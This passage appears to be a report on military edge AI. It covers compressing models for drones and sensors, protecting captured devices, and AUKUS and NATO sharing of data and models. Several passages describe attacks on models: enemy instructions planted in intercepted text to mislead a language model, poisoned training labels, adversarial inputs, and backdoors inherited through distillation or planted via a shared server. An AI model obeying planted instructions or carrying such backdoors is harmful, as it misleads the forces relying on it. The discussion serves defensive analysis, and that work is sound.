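The memory figures cover only the weights, at four bytes or one byte each. A model also needs memory for intermediate results. The small version's first layer turns a picture into 32 grids of 320 by 320 numbers, which take 3.3 MB at 8 bits each. The simplest processors, such as those in household appliances, often have less than 1 MB of working memory.

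The small version needs about 16.5 billion operations per picture, or 500 billion a second for smooth video. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers can manage this easily. The V2U and the German-American Vector reconnaissance drones in Ukraine carry one. Larger pictures are harder to process. If software shrinks a picture 4,000 pixels wide to 640, a vehicle 40 pixels long becomes about 6 pixels long and may disappear. Cutting a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels into 35 tiles keeps the detail but takes 35 times as much computation.

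Electric power matters most for sensors that spend long periods waiting for something to detect. A computer that draws 15 watts empties a 100-watt-hour battery in under seven hours, while one that draws 0.1 watts lasts about six weeks. Designers therefore often run a tiny model continuously on the incoming sound and start a larger one when the tiny model detects something. Nearly all the power also turns into heat. In a sealed, waterproof case without a fan, a processor may have to slow down to avoid damage, so it may run slower on a summer afternoon than it did in a cool laboratory.

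Cost is another limit, because armies lose these devices in large numbers. CSIS found that Ukrainian add-on modules with a camera and a small computer cost about $50 to $100. Britain and Ukraine have started a joint project on low-power AI chips for unmanned systems, according to the defence publication Janes.

### Making a model fit

**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits, using the same kind of rounding that shortens model updates. If the weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, a weight of 0.30 stays at 0.30 with 8 bits. With 4 bits there are only 15 levels, about 0.18 apart, and 0.30 becomes 0.36. A single unusually large weight widens the gaps between levels, which increases the rounding error for the other weights. Engineers therefore give each small block of weights its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for example, raises the average from 4 bits per weight to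 4.5.

In *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, Jacob, Kligys and colleagues at Google (2018) trained networks with rounded numbers to prepare them for running on such numbers. At 8 bits, the accuracy of a widely used image classifier fell from 76.4 to 74.9 per cent. On a phone, the method cut an object detector's running time by up to half and lowered its score by less than 2 per cent of the original value.

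Storing numbers in fewer bits saves power as well as space. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Pool and colleagues, 2015) lists the energy for fetching a 32-bit number from main memory as 640 picojoules, against 3.7 for multiplying two such numbers. Fetching weights from memory can therefore use far more of the battery than the arithmetic does.

**Pruning**, introduced earlier as a way to shrink updates, also saves memory on the device. Han and colleagues cut an image classifier from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. But the remaining weights were scattered, and ordinary chips gain little speed from this kind of pruning. Removing whole groups of weights makes a model faster on any chip but usually reduces accuracy more.

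Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruning barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on some classes and on unusual images. A coalition's compressed model could therefore become worse at recognising a rare launcher without much change in its average accuracy, so engineers should test each class again after compression.

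**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". In the earlier softmax example, a picture scored 0.976 for "tank", 0.018 for "truck" and 0.007 for "bus". A student learns little more from these scores than from the label. Dividing the raw outputs by 4 before applying softmax gives 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17, from which the student also learns that this tank looks more like a truck than a bus.

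Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) tested distillation on speech in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A single model classified 58.9 per cent of short sound segments correctly, and ten models together classified 61.1 per cent. One student model trained to imitate the ten reached 60.8 per cent with a tenth of the computation needed to run them. A student can also inherit mistakes, and possibly a backdoor, from the models it imitates.

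**Early exit** lets a network stop computing once an early prediction has high enough confidence. If the first exit comes after a fifth of the computation and classifies 70 per cent of pictures, the average computation falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44 of the original. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2016) cut a deep network's average time per picture from 138 to 74 milliseconds, while accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 per cent.

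The savings depend on the scene, which an enemy can influence. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2021) found in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* that altered pictures could remove 90 to 100 per cent of the benefit by keeping a network from reaching its confidence threshold. Designers must also provide enough battery and cooling for the slowest case. Models are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, so a network may stop at the first exit and mislabel a vehicle of a kind it has not seen before.

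### Language models on a laptop

At the edge, language models could summarise patrol reports, translate, or answer questions from manuals when there is no connection to a headquarters. They are much larger than image models. One with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits, plus roughly 1 GB to keep track of a text of 8,000 tokens, which are short words or parts of words.

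Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it has to read all the weights for each token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most 6 tokens a second from the 16-bit version and 22 from the smaller one. Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran over half a million tests on one family of models in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. Well-tuned 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, and 4-bit weights lowered it by about the same amount.

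*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on military tasks. The company EdgeRunner AI took an open model from OpenAI with about 21 billion weights and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The original model fits in 16 GB of memory and uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it fast for its size.

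The company wrote four sets of test questions, on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Its model matched or beat GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, except on the medical questions when GPT-5 reasoned at length and on the general knowledge questions when GPT-5 reasoned briefly. The company designed both the model and the tests, and answering questions about doctrine is easier than making sense of six contradictory reports from a town under attack.

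In Ukraine, the Griselda system extracts places, units and events from soldiers' chats and intercepted Russian calls, though it may not run on small computers. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts human labour by 99 per cent. Because the intercepts contain the enemy's words, the enemy could plant instructions in them to mislead a language model that processes the text.

Open models help both sides. In 2026 Bondar found that Russia was adapting open American, French and Chinese models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. An enemy can also download the model a coalition started from and practise attacks on it.

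### Models that age

A model's accuracy falls as the enemy changes its equipment, and nothing on the device shows that this has happened. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of enemy vehicles, and each month the enemy fits a tenth of its uncovered vehicles with covers that cut recognition to 30 per cent. After six months, 53 per cent of the vehicles are still uncovered, and the model recognises 0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 30, or about 57 per cent, of all the vehicles.

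Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates all the stations remotely. Ukrainian companies also retrain their image models frequently because of decoys and new camouflage, according to CSIS. This supports Cirincione and Verma's view that existing training data would soon lose their value. But the retraining mostly takes place away from the front, and there is little public evidence that devices in combat learn from one another through federated learning.

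Bondar describes a Russian product for retraining models closer to the front. Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt, collects a unit's own footage, checks it, retrains the model and sends the updated model back to the drones. One version, for tactical units in the field, accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, which makes poisoning harder but also prevents the model from learning from what other units have seen. It is unclear whether Russian forces use Mushtra-E, and Kronshtadt was in severe financial trouble by August 2025.

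Updates still have to reach the device. The 8-bit version of the small detector in the table takes an hour to send at 16 kbit/s, or just under a minute at 1 Mbit/s. The 4.5 GB language model would take 26 days at 16 kbit/s and 10 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Devices that return to base can get updates by cable. For a sensor left behind on a hill, engineers may have to choose a smaller model so that they can replace the model over the link.

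### Captured devices and what protection costs

An enemy can learn a lot from a captured device. Ukrainian specialists learned from recovered V2U drones which computer they used, when their makers stopped fitting a modem and, from the software, that a cargo version was probably planned. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from companies with headquarters in the United States. If the device contains a model, the enemy can use it and search it for weaknesses, which puts every other device with the same model at risk.

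Ukrainian developers told CSIS that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks but needs much longer to copy encrypted software. Encryption makes a model's stored weights unusable without a key. But the device has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an enemy who captures it while it is switched on may find them in its memory. A device that stores the key needs a protected chip, which adds cost and limits the choice of hardware.

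A person can supply the key instead. One widely used Ukrainian add-on requires a PIN before each mission. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 combinations, and a machine trying one per second would try them all in under three hours. A lockout after several wrong attempts prevents this, but it also shuts out a tired soldier who keeps mistyping.

Signing updates protects devices against false models. The maker uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, and the device checks the code with a matching public key before installing the model. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and takes 0.03 seconds to send at 16 kbit/s. One designed to resist quantum computers is 2,420 bytes long and takes 1.2 seconds. It is harder to guard the secret key and, in a coalition, to agree who holds it. The signed file also needs a version number, or the enemy could resend an old, genuine model with a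 known weakness. A signature proves only who signed the model, so a poisoned model passes the check if the maker signed it without knowing it was poisoned.

A model with an expiry date stops working unless the device receives a renewal. Jamming makes the date hard to choose. If each device has a 30 per cent chance per day of a good enough link, 8 per cent will go a full week without one, and a seven-day limit would shut them down. A 14-day limit would shut down fewer than 1 per cent, but would give the enemy twice as long with a captured device. Devices also need a clock that the enemy cannot set back, and many take their time from satellite signals that jammers block.

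Expiry gives little protection against an enemy who works fast. Recent attacks need about 1,000 queries, which a captured device can process in less than two minutes. Limiting how many pictures the device processes would help, but a camera on a busy road may legitimately process about 1,000 in the same time.

No protection is complete, so a coalition also has to be able to replace a model after a loss. Sending the small detector to 200 devices in turn over one 16 kbit/s channel would take more than eight days. A single broadcast would take an hour, provided that all 200 were switched on, within range and free of jamming at the same time.

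## Sharing data and models between allies, from 2019 proposals to systems in use

Allies must decide what each will share before they can train or update a model together. Verma and colleagues set out two options in 2019. In data sharing mode, partners send their training data to one or more members with enough computing power, who train a model on all of it. In model sharing mode, partners keep their data and exchange only models, as in federated averaging. Both options concern training, but allies also need to exchange live information, such as radar tracks and the positions of their own troops. NATO's newest systems mainly serve that purpose.

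### Making contributions fit together

Partners' data rarely match. One ally may store video at low resolution and another at high resolution, and they may have different names for the same thing. In the town, the British might label a vehicle "van", the Americans "panel truck" and Kish "light vehicle". Verma and colleagues propose a data curator, a program that converts all the data to one format and one set of labels before training. It follows simple rules, such as "if a label from Kish is 'light vehicle', change it to 'van'".

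Such a rule works only if both labels cover the same things. If Kish also uses "light vehicle" for armoured scout cars, the curator will relabel those as vans too, and somebody will have to look at the pictures again. Converting formats has a similar limit, because enlarging a blurred picture adds no detail.

People give the curator a template for these rules and a description of the partners and devices it is likely to encounter. The curator then writes the rules itself, adding new ones when a partner joins or an unfamiliar format arrives. This saves officers a lot of work, but a mistaken rule puts the same error into every recording it is applied to, which harms a model much more than random errors do.

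Exchanging models instead of data makes matching harder, because nobody sees all the data. Suppose only Kish has recordings of a certain drone. The British and American models never learn to use the label for that drone, and averaging the models pulls the Kish model towards theirs. Verma and colleagues call this the missing classes problem, and one of their remedies is for partners to exchange a few examples so that everyone has some of each class. That works for any task, but each partner has to release some data.

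Their other remedy does not require partners to exchange data. The software finds the range of inputs each partner's training data cover, and uses each model only within its range. For example, a British model might be trained on radar targets flying at 20 to 100 kilometres an hour, and an American one on targets flying at 60 to 200. The software would use the British model for a target at 30, the American one at 150, and a combination of the two at 80. At 300, it could report that neither ally has relevant data.

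Verma and colleagues tried both remedies on the electronic component that three sites had measured under different conditions. Simply combining the three models gave a poor approximation of the true curve, while both remedies came reasonably close. The selector needs ranges that are easy to define, so it suits measurements such as speed or voltage but not raw pictures or sound. The number of models can also grow quickly. Three partners can form seven combinations, counting each model on its own, and ten partners can form 1,023, although many of these would never be needed.

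Averaging also requires models with the same internal structure. Verma and colleagues left converting one structure into another as an open problem. Allies that buy models from different companies may therefore have to combine the models' answers instead of averaging the models themselves.

Partners reveal information about themselves even before training begins. In the system that Verma and colleagues describe, each partner first sends the server statistics about its training data, and the server replies with instructions for converting the data. An ally that reports no recordings from the east of the town reveals to its partners that it has no sensors there.

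### What an ally's data are worth

The curator also has to decide whether to accept what a partner offers. Verma and colleagues use two measures. The quality of information compares a set of data, I, with the ground truth, G, meaning the real state of affairs:

QoI(I) = Δ(I, G)

Here Δ is a distance between two sets of information. The value of information depends on the task, A, and on what the receiver already has:

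VoI(J | I, A) = δ(a(J + I), a(I))

J is the new data, a(I) is the decision or model produced from the old data alone, and δ is the distance between two decisions. A thousand flawless recordings of slamming doors are high-quality data, but they have little value to an ally that already has plenty of them.

Suppose the British train one model with the Kish data and one without, then test both on 1,000 recordings. If the models label 60 of them differently, and δ is the share of labels that differ, the value of the data is 0.06. The curator accepts data only if its quality and value both pass a threshold. It can also require a minimum level of trust in the partner, and can apply that requirement to only some labels.

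Both measures have weaknesses. Quality is a distance from the truth, G, so a smaller number is better, but the acceptance rules require quality above a threshold, so the software has to reverse the scale. A more serious problem is that nobody has G in the field. The curator estimates quality partly by checking whether new data agree with data it has already accepted, and the first recordings of a new drone might fail that check. Value counts any change in the decisions, so the 60 changed labels could be corrections or new mistakes.

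The acceptance rule introduced earlier is simpler for honest partners, because new data help if they increase the amount of noise-free data. Suppose the British hold 10,000 samples, 5 per cent of them wrong, and Kish offers 4,000, 20 per cent of them wrong.

| Training data | Samples | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| British data alone | 10,000 | 9,500 | 5% |
| With all 4,000 Kish samples, if all are new | 14,000 | 12,700 | 9.3% |
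| If only the 800 bad Kish samples are new | 10,800 | 9,500 | 12% |

The British should accept the data if all 4,000 samples are new, even though the share of errors nearly doubles. If they already have the 3,200 good ones, they gain nothing. The same rule applies to recall, the share of real targets that a model finds, because its upper limit also rises with the number of correct samples. That limit is 1 − C₁·e^(−Q(1−ν)), where C₁ is another constant that depends on the subject. The exponent is half the one for precision, so reducing missed targets by a given proportion takes at least twice as many additional correct samples as reducing false alarms by the same proportion.

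The rule fails against deliberate corruption because it counts errors regardless of where they fall. Suppose the British data include 200 correctly labelled pictures of one type of rocket launcher. An enemy inside Kish's network labels 800 pictures of that launcher "truck", and Kish sends them along with 3,200 honest samples. The number of correct samples still rises to 12,700, so the data still meet the rule for acceptance. But the training data now contain four times as many pictures of the launcher labelled "truck" as labelled correctly. Measuring value could make this worse, since the poisoned pictures change the model's decisions and so look useful.

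### The AUKUS trials, 2023 to 2026

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone furthest in testing such exchanges on real equipment. In April 2023, their drones searched together for military vehicles at Upavon in southern England. The UK Ministry of Defence announced the following month that the three countries had exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in flight, and called both world firsts.

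Retraining in flight would be a quick way to handle distribution shift, if it works well. The announcement left out the models' accuracy before and after retraining, the number of new examples they needed, and whether the training ran on the drones or on the ground. A model that can improve in ten minutes from twenty pictures would be far more useful at the tactical edge than one that needs a fast link and a team of engineers.

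Later trials followed a similar pattern.

| Trial | What the governments reported | What they did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, England | Models exchanged and retrained in flight | Accuracy before and after retraining |
| Early 2024, United States | Joint use of AI-enabled sensors in a large army exercise | How much time the sensors saved |
| July 2025, Australia | Shared algorithms on a patrol aircraft; AI on air, land and sea vehicles | Missed targets and false alarms |
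| March 2026, England | Mission and sensor data exchanged through a shared command hub | Delay, and performance under jamming |

The 2024 trial was part of the US Army's Project Convergence exercise. Britain said the technology was meant to shorten the time between sensing a target and responding to it. The Australian Department of Defence has published the most complete list of the later trials. At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used AI to detect, disrupt and delay a landing from the sea in the Shoalwater Bay training area, with a military headquarters directing simulated strikes.

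In the same exercise, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried algorithms that are the closest thing to a joint model in service. The three countries developed them together to analyse sound from each nation's sonobuoys, which are floating microphones that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. The three defence ministers had announced the plan in December 2023. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the algorithms help crews locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. Speed alone is hard to interpret, because a fast program could still mistake many other noises for submarines. The governments have not said whether they pooled their recordings to build the algorithms or exchanged models.

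At the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, the partners exchanged data between national systems in near real time. In an earlier trial, in October 2024, they had operators in the United States steer uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators in Jervis Bay steered systems off the American coast.

Together with TORVICE, the 2023 trial of robotic vehicles under attack, these exercises are good evidence that three close allies can connect their systems and run each other's software, but not that sharing improves the models. To show an improvement, the partners would have to run each national model and the joint one on the same recordings and publish at least an outline of the results. The three countries have also shared intelligence for decades, which makes them an easy case compared with the 32 members of NATO.

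### From Ukraine's DELTA to the Data Backbone

In May 2026, British, French and Estonian troops held an exercise in the forests of southern Estonia. The British flew drones, the French had attack drones and jammers, and an Estonian radar scanned for hostile aircraft. According to *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the soldiers' phones showed only their own country's positions, and the British and French could not receive the Estonian radar data. As a result, they could not easily work out who was best placed to stop an incoming drone.

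Buying the same equipment does not solve this. Major Ben Schiff of the US Army described an exercise in which American and Italian troops had the same phones and software but still could not exchange data. American soldiers photographed their maps and posted the pictures in a group chat. A picture of a map shows a person where troops were, but other software cannot easily use it. It is also soon out of date, because a soldier walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in ten minutes.

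The model for a better system was Ukraine's DELTA. It combines radar, sensor and other data into a digital map of Ukrainian and Russian forces that troops at every level can open on a laptop or phone. Schiff spent several months in Ukraine watching how the army used it. One day, far more Russian missiles than usual got through the air defences. Engineers searched the data in DELTA and found within an hour that the missiles had begun their final dive at a different altitude, and Ukraine moved its defences to match.

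That discovery was possible because Ukraine had already set up hundreds of sensors and kept their recordings, and had declassified information about Russian positions so that more people could see it. A single government made both decisions during an invasion. For an alliance, copying DELTA's software is easier than getting 32 governments to agree in peacetime on what to declassify.

Engineers at the US Army's innovation lab in Wiesbaden, Germany, built NATO's counterpart, the Data Backbone, in about six months. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that soldiers from Finland, Lithuania, Italy and other countries first used it together from 15 to 18 June 2026. They sent Lithuanian radar data through it to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would carry. By the end of the week, six other nations had joined the United States on the network.

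Participants compared the old arrangement to a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for each pair of systems, and the new one to a radio channel that everyone can tune in to. If each of 32 nations has ten systems, linking every pair takes 320 × 319/2, or 51,040 connections, while linking each system to a common connection point takes 320. Messages must still mean the same thing in every system, so the new arrangement does not fix the mismatched labels that Verma and colleagues described.

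By December, the engineers had tested the Data Backbone in controlled settings in Romania and Britain, and all NATO nations had agreed to back it. Colonel Teddy Kleisner of US Army Europe and Africa told the Associated Press that the technology works and that the harder obstacles are bureaucratic. The controlled tests support his claim about the technology, but the public accounts do not mention a test under heavy jamming. Adamowski (2026) reports in *US Army officials want unique ‘data backbone’ to power NATO eastern defense* that the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, the defence plan the network supports, is due to have a first counter-drone capability in 2027.

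The main obstacle is secrecy, because the Data Backbone is designed for unclassified data. Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO’s data-sharing system faces political hurdle* quotes Kleisner as saying that deciding what to declassify can take weeks. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in a minute, so governments have to decide in advance which kinds of data to release and let software apply those decisions. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London research institute, thought the system could do little in real operations unless members declassify more.

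Members differ on how much data they will share. The British Army is helping to develop the system, but Britain's Ministry of Defence said it would not declassify sensitive information just to put it on the network. Germany's defence ministry said success depends on each nation's willingness to take part and provide data. The Estonian commander, Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, wants the system and complained that "we always crash into the issue of national rules". Estonia borders Russia and would be the first to need its allies' data.

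### Classification, release and approval

National rules give information a classification level, which indicates how much harm disclosure would do, and a release marking, which lists the countries that may receive it. If a British radar recording is secret and releasable only to the United States and Australia, a French officer with the right clearance still cannot see it.

NATO's Digital Backbone is a plan for connecting the alliance's own systems to those of its members. Sharing on it must follow alliance policies and security agreements (NATO, 2024). The US Army's Data Backbone is a separate project. Under NATO's data principles, information should be protected at its source, according to rules set by whoever produced it. AFCEA describes the method, data-centric security, which keeps information at the right classification wherever it moves. Each item carries its own label and encryption,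 and software checks a reader's nationality, clearance and role before opening it. Older systems mostly protect the network instead, so anyone with access can often read much of what is on it.

These rules suit radar tracks better than models. Material derived from secret information normally stays secret until someone reviews it, and a reviewer cannot tell what a model reveals by reading its weights. If a joint model contains contributions from Britain, the United States and Kish, each may claim a say in whether to share it with a fourth country. An ally that leaves the coalition can ask its partners to delete its recordings, but removing their influence from a trained model may mean retraining it without them.

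Sending a model abroad may also need a licence, because American arms export rules can treat military software and technical data like weapons parts. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries exchange many such items without individual licences, but most NATO members have no equivalent.

Some rules have fallen behind. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, says in Developments Today's *NATO sees governance, not data supply, as the bottleneck* that members rely on exceptions and workarounds to share intelligence bought from companies. In November 2025, Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, said that the equipment for a cloud system to handle data from the war in Ukraine was ready, but that NATO had no policy for accrediting it, meaning formally approving it as secure (Defense One, 2025). He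 had hoped to have the system running in January 2026.

Accreditation also happens country by country. An official at NATO's communications agency told Breaking Defense that approval in one country makes the next one easier to get, but that approval across the whole alliance is still difficult.

A secure system may still run a bad model, so AI needs a separate kind of approval. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles for responsible use, including reliability, traceability and governability, which covers the ability to switch a system off. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard to turn the principles into checks. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own requirements for dependable AI in 2024. These documents set out what developers should consider, but they don't give an officer the error rates of a particular model, such as how often a Kish model mistakes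 a tractor for a tank in snow.

Separate national approvals would also be slow. If ten allies each took 90 days, as the NGA's process for companies does, and worked one after another, a model would be two and a half years old by the end. Even if they all worked at once, a model that engineers update every month would be three versions behind. Federated learning makes approval harder because every round produces a new model, and approving three national models gives little evidence about their average. Allies could shorten the process by agreeing on common test recordings and accepting one another's results.

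### Maven in NATO and its European rivals

NATO has also bought a ready-made system, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven and combines battlefield data with AI analysis to help commanders find targets and make decisions. NATO staff began training on it in August 2025. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that the alliance's version reached initial operating capability in 2026, meaning it was ready for limited use, and that all 32 members have access. It is available throughout Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations, and the alliance plans to extend it further.

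Colonel Arnel David, who directs the rollout, says senior commanders support it but many officers of his rank would rather keep using PowerPoint. He calls these officers the "frozen middle" and says their thinking is dangerous. Some may just dislike change, but any who have seen no accuracy figures for the alliance's version also have a reason to be careful.

Poland has gone further and bought Maven for its own forces. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed the contract on 27 November 2026 after three years of work and tests. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, put the price at about $300 million over five years. The system, codenamed Saturn, will cover every command and branch and handle classified and unclassified information. Kosiniak-Kamysz said that the keys, servers and data would belong exclusively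 to the Polish military, and that no other product on the market could do as much. Poland will continue developing two AI systems of its own.

France chose to build a rival to Maven, Arcadia, with companies including Mistral AI, Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asking whether allies should "adopt Maven blindly". The army had tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, and planned to test it with allies in Poland in June.

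Justel also argued that Maven did not incorporate the requirements of Federated Mission Networking, NATO's standards for connecting national command systems. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the principles of these standards and of two related data security standards, and that the company was working towards official certification. David said his team had already connected Maven to more than ten NATO systems. Both sides can be right, since a system may exchange data before it has passed all the tests. Certification would matter most to a country that does not use Maven but wants to connect to it.

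French and German leaders signed a declaration in July 2026 on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). A French procurement official gave Reuters the earlier date of mid-2027, but for a working version that troops could use, so the two dates may refer to different stages.

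Other countries' defence ministries are also trying to rely less on American technology, according to Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026) summarises the details. Germany's shortlist excludes Palantir. A source familiar with the plans said that none of the candidates matches Palantir's software but that they could meet about 80 per cent of the army's needs within a year. The Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir products, wants to switch to European software within two years. The German company Helsing says it could deliver an early version of its system, Clarity, to the German brigade in Lithuania within months.

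Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* agree that Europe has no equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience. Whether a system with 80 per cent of Palantir's functions would be enough depends on which functions are missing. An army could manage for a while without automatic briefing slides, but not without a connection to its neighbour's radar.

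### One common data layer or national data with shared models

In Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025), Goffus says that NATO members already have enough sensors to track many air threats, but that the data sit in incompatible systems. He wants a common data layer in the cloud, and says that the problem is culture, process and policy, not technology. Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) similarly concludes that the alliance has capable sensors but lacks speed, integration and trust.

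The alternative, which follows from the work of Verma and colleagues, is for each nation to keep its recordings and exchange models or conclusions with its allies. France and Germany mainly want control over their data and software, which is a somewhat different position because it is compatible with sharing a good deal of data through common standards.

Sharing data and sharing models partly meet different needs. The British soldiers in Estonia had to know where the French were at that moment, and they could not have learned this by exchanging models. Live positions and radar tracks must be sent as data. They are also small enough that a 16 kbit/s channel could carry 20 track updates of 100 bytes each per second. For training, allies can choose either approach, because a nation can contribute to a model while keeping years of recordings at home.

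Common data also saves time when nobody yet knows what to look for. Ukraine's engineers found the change in the missiles' dive because they could search the recordings for something nobody had expected. Federated learning, however, improves a model for a task that partners have already defined. If the recordings had been in 32 national archives, someone would first have had to guess that altitude mattered, and then ask every ally to check.

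Supporters of national control have the better argument on secrecy. Recordings can reveal where a sensor is and how well it works, and a country cannot take back what an ally has learned from them. Exchanging models instead reduces this exposure but does not remove it, because a model can leak some of its training data. The data-centric security proposed by the other side controls only who can open a file, so it cannot stop an authorised reader from passing on the contents.

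An ally that controls where its data are stored may still depend on a supplier. The Data Backbone is open source and common to all allies, so they can read and repair its code, but the US Army currently maintains it and provides the security updates. Maven belongs to a company, Palantir. Poland's keys and servers should keep others from accessing its data, but they do not guarantee that Palantir will fix a fault or support the system after five years. European software would not remove every American supplier either. *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business was the first to win approval to handle sensitive data for all NATO members.

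Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) cites Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the American satellite internet service, as a case in which a private company's decisions could affect military operations. AFCEA describes a similar worry in a debate about an earlier generation of networked warfare. A critic named Boyer feared that Washington would hold all the "keys" to a shared system. His opponent, Schmitt, partly agreed but put more weight on the partnership with the United States.

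If Poland uses Maven, France uses Arcadia, and Germany and the Netherlands choose something else, the allies will need common standards even more than they do now. Without them, the soldiers in Estonia will have better maps but still will not see one another's positions on them.

Losing the link hurts a common layer more, because a unit cut off by jamming keeps the data and models on its devices but loses access to a service in a distant data centre. The remedy is to keep copies of the map and the models close to the front and to show how old each position is. A national system needs the same precautions, because a patrol can lose the link to its own headquarters just as easily as the link to an ally.

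The harm from one intrusion depends less on where the data are than on how much each user can open. If each of 32 members has a 1 per cent chance per year that an enemy breaks into its systems, the chance that the enemy gets into at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99³², or about 28 per cent. If every member can read everything on a common layer, a single break-in exposes all the alliance's shared data. The intruder gets much less if members can open only what they need, or if the recordings stay with the member that made them.

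When allies share models instead of recordings, an enemy who breaks into the server that combines the models can plant a backdoor that every ally then installs, though the enemy gets none of the original recordings directly. Each nation would have to test every new version on its own recordings before using it, and be able to go back to the previous one.
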